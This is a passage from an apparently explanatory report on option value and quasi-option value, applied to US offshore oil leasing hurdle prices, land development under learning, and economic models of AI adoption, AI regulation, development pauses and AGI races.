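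The D.C. Circuit accepted that delay has "a tangible present economic benefit" but ruled that the department could consider that benefit in words, without calculating it. The non-profit had not offered an established method for the calculation, and it conceded that the department had never attempted one. The judges also thought the calculation would require difficult estimates of future technology and still-unknown harms, and they cited Livermore's own article on how much data it would need. They called their ruling narrow and said that if the method had been well established, refusing to use it might have been irrational.

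The judges treated "informational value" and "option value" as two names for the same thing, and counted cheaper drilling among the benefits of waiting. A predictable fall in costs is a good reason to wait, but it isn't information. The factory that would cost 1,350 next year instead of 1,600 also had a predictable fall in cost, and its quasi-option value was zero. If an agency's calculation for a later schedule already includes lower drilling costs, adding them to a figure for informational value would count them twice.

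The department got some of the benefit of delay without calculating it. It put the sales in the Chukchi and Beaufort Seas, off northern Alaska, late in the five-year schedule, partly so that it could gather more information first. It can also cancel a scheduled sale. This lets officials base the later choice on what they learn, which is how a planner obtains quasi-option value.

### The hurdle price

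The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which runs the leasing for the department, also uses a computer model to compare leasing now with waiting. The model, described in BOEM's *Economic Analysis Methodology* (2023), estimates the social value of leasing an area under the current schedule and of waiting five years for the next one. The *hurdle price* is the lowest oil and gas price at which leasing now is worth more than waiting. It plays the same role as the threshold V\* in investment theory, although the bureau assumes that prices tend to return to a long-run trend.

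For the schedule beginning in 2024, the results were:

| Area | Hurdle price per barrel | Forecast price per barrel | Estimated environmental and social cost per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook Inlet, Alaska | $31.00 | $85.02 | $0.11 |
| Gulf of Mexico | $34.00 | $80.70 | $0.12 |

The prices are for a mix of oil and gas with the energy of one barrel of oil. The last column is the bureau's total cost estimate for a large field divided by the size of the field.

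In this model, the test for adding quasi-option value gives different results for prices and environmental costs. Prices vary at random, and the company can respond by exploring or developing later, or by letting the lease expire. The hurdle price therefore already includes the value of learning about prices, and adding it again would count it twice. Environmental costs enter as a single estimate, so the model leaves out the value of learning more about them.

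To include quasi-option value, an analyst would need to calculate the value of waiting for both price news and environmental news, then subtract the value of waiting for price news alone. Calculating a separate quasi-option value from environmental news and adding it would usually give the wrong amount, because the value of environmental news depends on what happens to prices. If the price of oil collapses, for example, companies won't drill, and information about spills no longer matters.

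The correction would probably not change the bureau's conclusion if its estimates are roughly right. In the Gulf, the forecast price is nearly $47 above the hurdle, and the estimated environmental cost is 12 cents. That cost would have to turn out hundreds of times higher than estimated to close the gap. The correction could matter if the 12-cent estimate leaves out the worst possibilities. The bureau deals with catastrophic spills in a separate chapter, and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster showed how much damage one can do.

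The bureau also designed the test to avoid excluding areas. The test uses a field near the top of the range of possible sizes in each area, because the largest fields usually gain least from delay. When some commenters asked the bureau to use the average field instead, it replied that it didn't want to withhold an area that might contain even one field worth developing sooner. An area can therefore pass because a very large field there would be worth leasing now, even if the rest of the area would not be.

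The hurdle price alone does not determine the decision. Cook Inlet passed easily, but the schedule the government approved in December 2023 had only three sales, all in the Gulf, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Five-Year Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Program*.

In November 2025, under a new administration, the bureau proposed a schedule of 34 sales covering all or part of 21 of the country's 27 offshore planning areas. In BOEM's *11th National Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Leasing Draft Proposed Program* (2025), forecast prices exceed the hurdle price in every proposed area with potential for development. The bureau calls this comparison "an option value perspective" on holding the sales.

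It also argues that because prices are volatile, including an area in the schedule now lets officials analyse it further. This uses the value of flexibility to argue for scheduling more areas, whereas Livermore used it to argue for delay. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different steps. Officials can remove an area from the schedule later, but an area they leave out normally has to wait for the next schedule. Once a company has bought a lease, the government can cancel it only in unusual circumstances and must pay compensation. The bureau rechecks the hurdle price against current prices before each sale.

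## Does waiting always bring the information?

Waiting doesn't always bring the information. The calculations so far have assumed *independent learning*, in which the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Under *dependent learning*, the only way to find out what development does is to develop. A planner who waits then learns nothing, so the prospect of learning becomes a reason to start developing now. Economists who model how fast society should adopt AI have made opposite assumptions about which kind of learning applies, and this explains much of their disagreement.

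### When only development teaches

Freeman's 1984 article got the sign of quasi-option value wrong but was right about dependent learning. Freeman considered a planner who learns nothing if the land stays untouched and everything if they develop even a little of it. Miller and Lad's *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (1984) independently made the same point about dependent learning.

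In the land example, development pays 10 immediately, and later either gains 40 (with probability 0.7) or loses 60. Suppose the planner can develop any share of the tract, with payoffs in proportion, and that only development reveals whether the later result will be a gain or a loss. Leaving the land untouched is now worth 10 instead of 28, because the planner won't know which it will be when they choose again. Developing all of it is still worth 20.

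The planner could instead clear a tenth of the land as a trial. This earns 1 immediately. If the news is good, they clear the rest and gain the full 40. If it is bad, they stop, having lost 6 instead of 60. The trial is worth

1 + (0.7 × 40) − (0.3 × 6) = 27.2

This is better than either waiting or developing everything, and it would still be better if the trial cost an extra 7 to monitor.

Clearing a share s is worth 28 − 8s, so the planner should clear only as much as is needed to reveal the truth. If the immediate payoff were 25 instead of 10, the trial would be worth 28 + 7s, and the planner should clear everything. Clearing everything is therefore better than the smallest trial only if the immediate payoff is more than 18, the quasi-option value in the original example.

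When learning depends on development, the charge on a small trial becomes a subsidy. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning values clearing a tenth of the tract now at 11, which is 16.2 too low, but values leaving the land alone correctly. The correct charge on the trial is therefore −16.2. The correct charge on clearing the whole tract is zero, because the information then arrives too late to affect any decision about the tract. The argument that "we have to develop in order to learn" supports a trial, but it supports developing the whole tract only if the lesson will be useful somewhere else.

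### Test wells and biologists

Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic but doubted that it applied to most conservation decisions. They asked whether development is the only source of the information, and how much development is needed to obtain it.

On the first question, they contrasted two kinds of uncertainty. An oil company that doesn't know whether there is enough oil off the California coast will probably have to drill exploratory wells to find out. But the arguments about quasi-option value had mostly concerned the benefits of preservation, which biologists discover through research. A proposal to develop a valley may prompt this research, but the information comes from the research itself, so the learning is independent of development.

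Graham-Tomasi agreed that oil exploration in a wilderness undermines the usual results, but thought that people often learn more when they conserve more. Biologists, for example, can't study a forest that has been cleared. The case for waiting is stronger when conservation lets people learn more.

A trial also has to leave the planner free to stop. An exploratory well on an offshore lease may show the company whether to continue, but the government gave up most of its own choice when it sold the lease.

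The second question, how much development is needed to learn anything, can reverse the answer. Suppose the immediate payoff from developing the land is −5 because the planner has to build roads first. Postponing without learning is worth 10, and developing everything is worth 5. A trial on a share s of the land is worth 28 − 23s, so a trial on a tenth is worth 25.7. But if the planner would have to clear more than 78 percent of the land to learn anything, the trial is worth less than 10 and the planner should postpone.

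Freeman had assumed that the smallest development reveals everything. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assumed instead that the chance of finding out rises with the share developed. Felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out, and felling more reveals more. In their model, research may also produce the answer independently. Applying their assumptions to the land example, with the immediate payoff back at 10, gives these results:

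| How the planner may learn the truth in time | Value of leaving all the land for now | Value of developing it all | Best share to develop now | Value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No way of learning | 10 | 20 | All | 20 |
| Research, which is certain to succeed | 28 | 20 | None | 28 |
| Any development at all | 10 | 20 | The smallest possible | Almost 28 |
| Development, with a chance equal to the share developed | 10 | 20 | 78% | 20.9 |
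| Research, with a 50% chance | 19 | 20 | All | 20 |
| Research, with a 50% chance, plus up to 50 points more from development | 19 | 20 | 56% | 21.8 |

When learning takes a lot of development, a trial is barely better than developing all the land. Attanasi and Montesano found that if development is worthwhile on average and is the only source of information, a planner should never leave more than half the land undeveloped.

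The last two rows show that the chance to learn by developing can either reduce or increase the amount of land a planner should develop. If research has an even chance of success, a planner who relies on it alone should develop all the land. One who can also learn by developing should develop only 56 percent, because they are now more likely to find out in time whether the rest is worth keeping. If research has a 60 percent chance of success, a planner who relies on it alone should leave the land untouched, but one who can also learn by developing should develop 44 percent.

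### AI when time is the teacher

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. The model economy has many sectors, and each can use the old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Society doesn't know whether a disaster will happen. If one is coming, it has the same chance of happening in every year until it does.

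A disaster damages every sector that uses the new technology, in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Only some of those sectors can switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that they harm learning.

Society learns simply because time passes. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, and the probability falls just as fast if nobody uses the technology. If the initial probability is 20 percent and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, the probability falls to 8 percent after 20 uneventful years and to 3 percent after 40.

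For the case where the two technologies are equally well suited to every sector, their rule is that a sector should switch when

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (D − 1)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)]

Qₙ and Qₒ are the output of the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracketed term is what a trapped sector loses. The sector gives up the old technology's output forever, and the damage it does, D times the new technology's output, exceeds what it produces.

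As time passes, μ falls and the gap in output grows, so sectors switch one after another, starting with those that have the least to lose. In their calibration, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, half the sectors can't switch back, and the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The new one improves by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. The discount rate is 4 percent. They report that full adoption should take about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. Their formula gives the stages in between:

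| Growth of the new technology | First sectors switch | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

A faster-growing technology is worth trying sooner, but the economy should take longer to adopt it everywhere, because its potential damage also grows faster and a short delay gives up a smaller share of everything the technology will eventually produce. As its growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

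Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from irreversibility and learning, as it did for Arrow and Fisher. Private firms would adopt the technology faster than the planner because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using it until the risk has fallen.

The long delays depend on the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good, so an early switch brings almost no benefit to set against the risk. If the new one were 20 percent better from the start, then under the same formula, the first sectors in the slower case would switch in year 3 instead of year 18, and the last in year 35 instead of year 43.

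The assumption about learning matters more. In the model, gradual adoption limits how many sectors a disaster can trap, but nobody learns anything from the early adopters. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this mostly for simplicity, but also argue that people can often recognise a technology's potential misuses before it is used everywhere. They note that early adoption might in practice help people learn, or might increase the risk, and leave experiments in a few sectors for future work.

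### AI when use is the teacher

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced that assumption. In this two-period model, a planner chooses what share x of the possible uses of AI to allow in the first period. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, causes a larger damage d. AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x, so a planner who allows no use learns nothing.

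Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. With no prospect of learning, the planner should allow AI only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. Now suppose the probability is 35 percent and the planner can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Full use in the first period has an expected loss of 0.4. But there is a 65 percent chance that AI turns out to be safe, in which case the planner gains 1 in the second period. That adds an expected gain worth 0.585 today. The total is 0.185, so the planner should allow full use immediately.

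In general, with a discount factor δ (here 0.9), full use is the best choice if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

In the example, this raises the threshold from 25 to 39 percent. (Gans's formula has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the proof give a plus.)

The result changes if the planner can't withdraw AI from the uses they have already allowed. Bad news is then useful only for the uses they have held back. The gain from learning is proportional to x(1 − x), the chance of finding out multiplied by the share of uses held back. It is zero when x is 0 or 1 and largest when x is one half.

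Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers may discover the harm without anyone adopting AI. This is Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption in a two-period form. The table uses the same numbers as above, and gives the lab a 50 percent chance of detecting a harm that exists. It shows how much use the planner should allow in the first period:

| How the planner learns | Can AI be withdrawn? | Harm 20% likely | Harm 27% likely | Harm 35% likely |
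|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Either | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 69% | 45% | 0% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prospect of lab learning never increases first-period use. When AI can't be withdrawn, it leads an optimistic planner, who would otherwise have allowed full use, to wait, which is the Arrow and Fisher result. The prospect of learning through use leads a pessimistic planner to allow more use if AI can be withdrawn. If it can't, an optimistic planner allows less use than they would without that prospect, and a mildly pessimistic one allows some instead of none. In both of these last cases the best plan is a partial rollout, as with the forest that yields information only as it is felled.

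Which row applies depends on the harm. Gans argues that lab tests work well when the thing being tested behaves much the same outside the lab, and regulators already screen drugs and building materials this way. Lab tests work less well when the harm depends on how large numbers of people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once everyone uses it. Gans also mentions schools, where AI may at first demotivate students and make their work harder to assess, but give them new ways to learn in the longer term. Together with Acemoglu and Lensman's worry that schools couldn't go back, this suggests trying chatbots in some schools first.

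Gans's case for speed assumes that harm will first appear in a form that society can survive and respond to. If the first sign of harm were a catastrophe, learning through use would not help. The assumption is more plausible for job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, which are Gans's main concerns. The model also has a single planner, but Gans points out that a country can learn from AI adoption elsewhere. Waiting does bring that country the information, although if every country waited, none would learn much.

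The 2023 open letter that prompted Gans's article called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not propose a pause in adoption, so people could have gone on using the existing systems and learning from them.

### Pilot, wait or deploy

Firms face a smaller version of the problem when they decide whether to install AI systems. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI now, waiting until the technology has improved, and running a pilot before deciding on full deployment. Tewari works at an investment firm that focuses on AI, and describes the numbers in the paper as illustrations rather than estimates.

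The value of using AI for one period is the firm's capability multiplied by the quality of the available AI. Capability includes well-organised data and staff who know how to check the output. In Tewari's example, the firm's capability is 0.8, the quality of AI today is 1, and full deployment costs 2. A firm that deploys now benefits immediately but gets only part of any later improvement, because its system is built around today's models. A firm that waits sees how good AI becomes and then deploys only if doing so is profitable. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing directly, but raises the firm's capability to 1.2.

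Without a pilot, the quality of AI has to rise above 2.5 before deployment covers its cost in the second period. After a pilot, it only has to rise above about 1.67. The pilot is better than waiting if its cost p is no more than the extra profit it makes possible:

p ≤ δ × (E[max{0, 1.2M − 2}] − E[max{0, 0.8M − 2}])

M is the future quality of AI, and δ is the discount factor, here 0.95. To be the best of all three choices, the pilot must also be worth more than deploying now. Tewari gives these values:

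| Expected future quality of AI | Share of the improvement that an early system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

In the second row, the pilot would be worth running at any cost up to 0.223. In the third, the firm should deploy now even if the pilot were free, because its system can absorb most of the later improvement.

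Faster progress can make a firm slower to commit, as it did for the whole economy in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Their reason was that a more capable technology does more damage, whereas Tewari's firm risks being stuck with an outdated system. If an early system captures only 20 percent of any improvement, better prospects for AI favour waiting over deploying now whenever the chance of profitable deployment later is above 25 percent. They favour a pilot over deploying now if the chance of profitable deployment after the pilot is above about 17 percent.

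Tewari's pilot isn't a trial in Freeman's sense. News about the quality of AI reaches every firm, including those that wait, so the learning is independent. The pilot makes the firm better at using AI, by an amount it knows in advance, but doesn't show whether AI is harmful or suits the business. Tewari acknowledges that real pilots also provide such information, which would add to their value.

Tewari advises firms to pilot things that will still matter when the underlying model changes, such as how to measure output quality, and to decide beforehand what result would lead them to deploy or to stop. The advice about deciding beforehand applies equally to dependent learning. Clearing a tenth of the land was worth 27.2 because the planner would stop if the news was bad. If the planner would clear the rest regardless, the trial would be worth only 11, and developing everything at once would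 be better.

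## What do people mean by option value when they argue about AI?

People who argue about how quickly to develop or regulate AI often appeal to option value. Most of them mean quasi-option value, the Dixit–Pindyck value or a mixture of the two. None of the arguments below relies on Weisbrod's premium, which depends on attitudes to risk, and none puts a figure on option value, so none counts it twice. This section therefore examines whether their conclusions follow.

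MichaelA (2023), in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, describes the usual argument. An action would be irreversible, and if we don't take it now we can still take it later, so we should hold off even if it would be worth taking were this our only chance. MichaelA thinks such arguments often get at something important but usually oversimplify. Dixit and Pindyck also conclude that one should sometimes wait even though the NPV is positive. But this follows only if waiting is worth more than acting now, which depends on what people will learn in the meantime and what would be lost by delaying.

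### A forum's definitions

That forum's wiki entry on option value, last edited in 2023, largely repeats an introductory guide posted there in 2020. The entry separates the three concepts, warns that writers often use the term without defining it, and notes that a positive quasi-option value doesn't mean one should delay. It is more careful on these points than much of the published literature.

The entry's formulas are less reliable. It correctly defines quasi-option value in words as the gain from learning, given that one delays. But it then explains the formula as the value of waiting minus the value of abandoning the project now, which also includes the simple option value. In the entry's widget factory example, this gives 773 instead of 227.

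The entry also treats the Dixit–Pindyck value as the value of waiting minus the value of building now. This correctly gives 173 for the original factory, but it gives 1,300 for the factory that costs 3,500. The firm should never build that factory, and its Dixit–Pindyck value is zero. Finally, the entry reserves "value of information" for information that one has to seek out, which isn't how Hanemann distinguished it from quasi-option value.

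### Delaying AI

In one exchange on the same forum, a participant cited the value of information and option value as two reasons to take more time before training the most powerful AI systems. The participant argued that the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible and that people are still learning about AI by studying it. If both terms refer to what people would learn during the delay, they are the same reason, because quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who waits.

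The participant's one numerical comparison was that raising the chance of an excellent future, rather than a mediocre one, by 2 percentage points would matter far more than reaching it ten years sooner. This depends on the discount rate. Suppose a ten-year delay raises the chance of the excellent future from 50 to 52 percent, and the mediocre future counts for nothing. Before discounting, the delay raises the expected value by 4 percent. Discounting at 0.1 percent a year reduces the value by about 1 percent over ten years, so waiting is better. At 1 percent a year the reduction is nearly 10 percent, so waiting is worse. The two rates reflect a disagreement about how much future people count, which can't be settled by calculating option value.

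Another participant objected that every action is irreversible in some sense and that large changes are usually harder to reverse than small ones, so the argument seemed to recommend delaying large changes in general, including the industrial revolution. The first participant replied that people at the time couldn't have used the extra information, and that caution might have been the right attitude beforehand even though things turned out well.

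The objection works against a general rule that large changes should wait, but not against an appeal to quasi-option value, which is zero when new information could not change the decision. The point about hindsight is also sound. In the land example, waiting is the better plan even though development turns out well 70 percent of the time.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, formalize the case for restraint. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society. It learns more as it scales up and as time passes, but it can't scale back down. From society's point of view, the firm is too eager to scale up, because it captures extra gains if the technology is good or escapes some of the harm if it is bad. A regulator, who may know less than the firm, caps the scale and revises the cap as news arrives.

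Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator should set the cap at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A firm that stops below the cap does so because of something it knows or expects to learn. Since the firm is keener on the technology than society is, society gains from its restraint too. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that holding back today gives "the option value of halting tomorrow". This is a form of quasi-option value, the value of later information to someone who has held back. They don't calculate it separately, and don't need to, because the value of the best path already includes it.

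They also mention that delay gives safety researchers and lawmakers time to make the technology less dangerous, a benefit that doesn't depend on learning. This report counts that gain as part of the simple option value, like the predictable fall in cost of the second factory. The forum participant, who wanted time to think and plan as well as to learn, may therefore have had two reasons after all.

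People still face risk during a pause if existing systems are already dangerous. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe if and only if it removes more future risk than people face while they are learning. In one scenario, pausing at the Automated Coder milestone cuts that probability from 75 to 15 percent, and starting the pause later does no better. A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier findings would have become outdated.

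Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. The absence of harm is weak evidence against the letter, for the same reason that the success of the industrial revolution is weak evidence against caution. Their point about learning is stronger, because a pause would have held it back.

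### Does irreversibility rule out expected value?

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies option value to individual decisions, arguing that people should keep the lead in some tasks done entirely on computers, such as planning a cancer treatment, partly because the consequences are irreversible. Li cites Dixit and Pindyck for the claim that the threshold for acting should reflect "not the expected outcome but the value of what is permanently forfeited by committing". Li also draws on Arrow and Fisher to conclude that a system built to maximise expected value will commit too early.

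But the value given up by committing is itself an expected value. In the land example, it is the 28 that the planner expects from waiting with learning. Dixit and Pindyck's threshold of twice the cost also comes from maximising expected value. A system that maximises expected value will commit too early if it leaves waiting with learning out of the comparison, and will wait if it includes it. Li comes close to making this point when criticising systems that treat a decision as a one-off calculation. The remedy is to let the system stop and ask when an answer might change what it does.

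Li's examples also differ in how much time they allow. An oncologist who waits for more evidence may let a tumour grow, and a content moderator in a political crisis may have only minutes. When there is little time to wait, the threshold for acting is only slightly above the ordinary NPV rule. Li adds the philosopher Hans Jonas's view that people should give extra weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible. Neither theory needs this claim about attitudes to risk.

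### Delaying AI law

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies investment theory to AI bills. Rinehart argues that regulators hold an option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are. This is a response to the common worry that governments are falling behind the technology. Rinehart uses the Dixit–Pindyck concept and quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who wrote that the choice is always between adopting now and deferring the decision.

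Rinehart writes that a new regulation's total value includes the value of preserving future flexibility. Taken literally, this has the sign wrong. A rule that is hard to repeal reduces flexibility, so the value of flexibility should be added to the value of waiting or subtracted from the value of the rule. Rinehart's conclusion makes sense only if the value is counted this way.

The conclusion also holds only if waiting does little harm. Rinehart argues that this is the case, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI, and agencies can protect consumers and recall products. Rinehart concedes that the government's option to regulate later leaves companies uncertain about future rules, but thinks hasty state laws would be worse. The argument is weakest on existential risks, where Rinehart says detection matters more than prevention. If the first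 thing anyone detects is the catastrophe, the option to regulate afterwards is worth nothing.

The same reasoning can therefore support delaying AI or delaying AI law, depending on which one we consider irreversible. These delays conflict, because a strict law holds AI back and postponing the law lets AI go ahead. A complete comparison has to account for both kinds of irreversibility.

Suppose AI has the same payoffs as development in the land example, with 10 this period if the government allows it and then a gain of 40 or a loss of 60. A strict law would keep AI out this period. Before the next period, everyone will learn whether AI brings the gain or the loss. The government will then try to repeal the law if the news is good, or to withdraw AI if the news is bad. Passing the law is worth 28 times the chance that repeal succeeds. Allowing AI is worth 20, plus 18 times the chance that withdrawal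 succeeds.

| Chance that the law can be repealed | Chance that AI can be withdrawn | Pass the law now | Leave AI alone for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 28 | 20 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 38 |
| 90% | 10% | 25.2 | 21.8 |
| 90% | 50% | 25.2 | 29 |
| 50% | 10% | 14 | 21.8 |

The first row assumes that only AI is irreversible, and the second assumes that only law is. With these payoffs, the law is the worse choice if its chance of repeal is below 71 percent, even if AI could never be withdrawn. The law is also worse if AI's chance of withdrawal is above 44 percent, even if repeal were certain.

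Higher stakes favour the law. If the later payoffs are +70 and −130, with the same average as before, and AI can never be withdrawn, the law is better whenever its chance of repeal is above 41 percent. But with the original payoffs, if people can learn about AI only by using it, the law is worth at most 10 and leaving AI alone is always better.

### Will anyone use the option?

The chances in the table depend partly on what future decision-makers are willing to do. Forum writers have examined this problem in debates about human extinction. One argument is that if we don't know whether humanity's future will be good, we should keep civilisation going so that our descendants can decide with better knowledge. Winston (2023), in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, replies that people in a terrible future would probably lack the power or the motivation to end it. If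 they had both, the future would be unlikely to be so terrible. Winston quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who think most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI.

In the land example, quasi-option value is the expected loss that the planner avoids in the bad future, so only the behaviour of whoever decides in that future matters. If that person stops with probability q, the quasi-option value is 18q and waiting is worth 10 + 18q. Waiting is better than going now only if q is above 56 percent. A wise decision in the good future adds nothing, because the planner would have developed the land then anyway.

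One reader thought Winston's title could mislead, since the argument applies to preventing extinction and not to every attempt to keep options open. Lukas Gloor, whom Winston also quotes, thinks option value still makes preventing extinction more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Another reader observed that the argument works best when the same person keeps an option open and later uses it. This is often not the case for a pause in AI development, because the people who call for one will seldom decide when it ends.

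In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose to make governments better at using their options. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend on the ability to regulate well later, through reporting and transparency rules, whistleblower protection, government testing of models and flexible legal powers. They agree with Rinehart that regulation is hard to change once it is in place, but unlike Rinehart they think governments can't simply wait. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may be too late to use its option.

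This is the most defensible use of option value among these arguments. Tewari cites a rule from Adner and Levinthal that a real option needs a credible right to act, a limited downside and a meaningful decision later. Winter and Bullock's proposals meet all three conditions if the government gets the legal powers and is willing to use them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar case for "building the brakes", meaning gaining the ability to restrain AI development if the evidence of danger grows.

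Winter and Bullock also want laws that are easier to correct. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. An agency in charge of the definition could have updated it without a new act. In the table, easier correction raises the chance of undoing a bad law, so the government gives up less by passing a law. Winter and Bullock accept that this would give more power to officials who answer less directly to voters.

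Their conclusion about spending goes further than option value can support. They say governments should spend an "almost unlimited amount" on these measures, and that a 5 percent chance of some positive impact would justify the cost a thousand times over. That would require the impact to be worth 20,000 times the cost. A programme costing $1 billion would need a 5 percent chance of a $20 trillion benefit, and "some positive impact" on a very important transition could be worth much less than that. In the land example, making sure that a government acts on bad news adds at most 18 to the value of waiting, and the first programmes may achieve most of that gain.

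### When a rival won't wait

All these arguments assume that someone who waits can still choose later. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) examines a race in which a rival takes that choice away. The race is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is a revised version of the 2025 paper.

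Two countries compete to deploy AGI, which costs I and is worth V if it is safe. The probability that it is safe, π, rises with time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, *both* countries lose D. The country that deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share S of the prize:

Leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

Each country deploys once leading is worth more than following. The expected loss (1 − π)D is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels, and a country deploys when V reaches I / [(1 − 2S)π], however bad the catastrophe would be.

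Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. The table gives the value of the prize at which each condition holds:

| Loss to each country, D | Rivals deploy | Leader gains compared with nobody deploying | The two countries gain together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 30 and D is 100, the leader expects to lose 6, but the follower expects to lose 20. Tan describes this as deploying despite a negative NPV. This report defines NPV as the value of deploying now minus the value of never deploying. Never deploying is worth −20 rather than zero, because the rival will deploy instead, so the NPV is positive, at −6 − (−20) = 14.

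Tan says that the value of waiting is effectively zero, but doesn't calculate a Dixit–Pindyck value and leaves pricing the option to future research. The result comes from assuming that the rival will go ahead. A single planner would gain a lot by waiting, but the race removes that option. Deploying now would give the two countries a combined loss of 26. Continuing safety research until AGI had a 95 percent chance of being safe would give them a combined gain of 8.5 before discounting, though it would take a little less than twice the total research time in Tan's model.

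Fear of a catastrophe can speed up the race. Suppose each country thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. When D is 100, being first lowers the expected loss by 10, enough to cover the cost of deployment, so each country would deploy for any positive prize. Tan infers that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", could accelerate the race if it convinced both sides that the danger was greater than they had thought.

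Tan's main remedy is a liability that falls only on the leader, so it doesn't cancel out. Because of an algebraic error, the minimum liability in the 2025 draft is zero when the winner takes everything, the case that most concerned Tan. Under the draft's own equations, it should be D. The revised version uses a higher target, the threshold at which the two countries gain together, which requires a liability of 2D. With the numbers above, a liability of 200 raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5.

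Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the damage of a global catastrophe, or collect it afterward. Tan therefore proposes that the leader post money in advance and forfeit it if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. But the formula assumes the leader pays only if the AGI proves unsafe. If the leader instead forfeits the money for any uncertified deployment, the required amount falls to 2(1 − π)D, or 40 instead of 200. That amount would still be enormous for an existential catastrophe, but it is more practical for the survivable disasters where Tan thinks liability would work best. The calculation also counts only the two racing countries, so harm to anyone else would raise the amount.

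A treaty could instead share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent would also raise the threshold to 62.5. As the possible loss grows, the share needed approaches one half.

Carlsmith doubts that the race has to work this way. In one example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes and wins, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If you expect your rival to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if you expect it to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. If winning is worth 100 to you and extinction is worth 0, rushing has an expected value of 50, so holding back is better if a world shared with your rival is worth more than about 56. Both countries can then end up going slowly without a treaty to force them, though they can also end up racing.

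Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, have done similar work. Tan replies that they model the time before a race starts, when restraint is still possible, whereas in Tan's model the race is under way. Tan and the RAND researchers therefore disagree about what each competitor can expect of the other. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would help while it showed that the rival was far from AGI, because the leader would then have time to wait. Once it showed that the rival was close, it might trigger a final sprint.

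## What happens when option value is counted beside the expected cost of an AI catastrophe?

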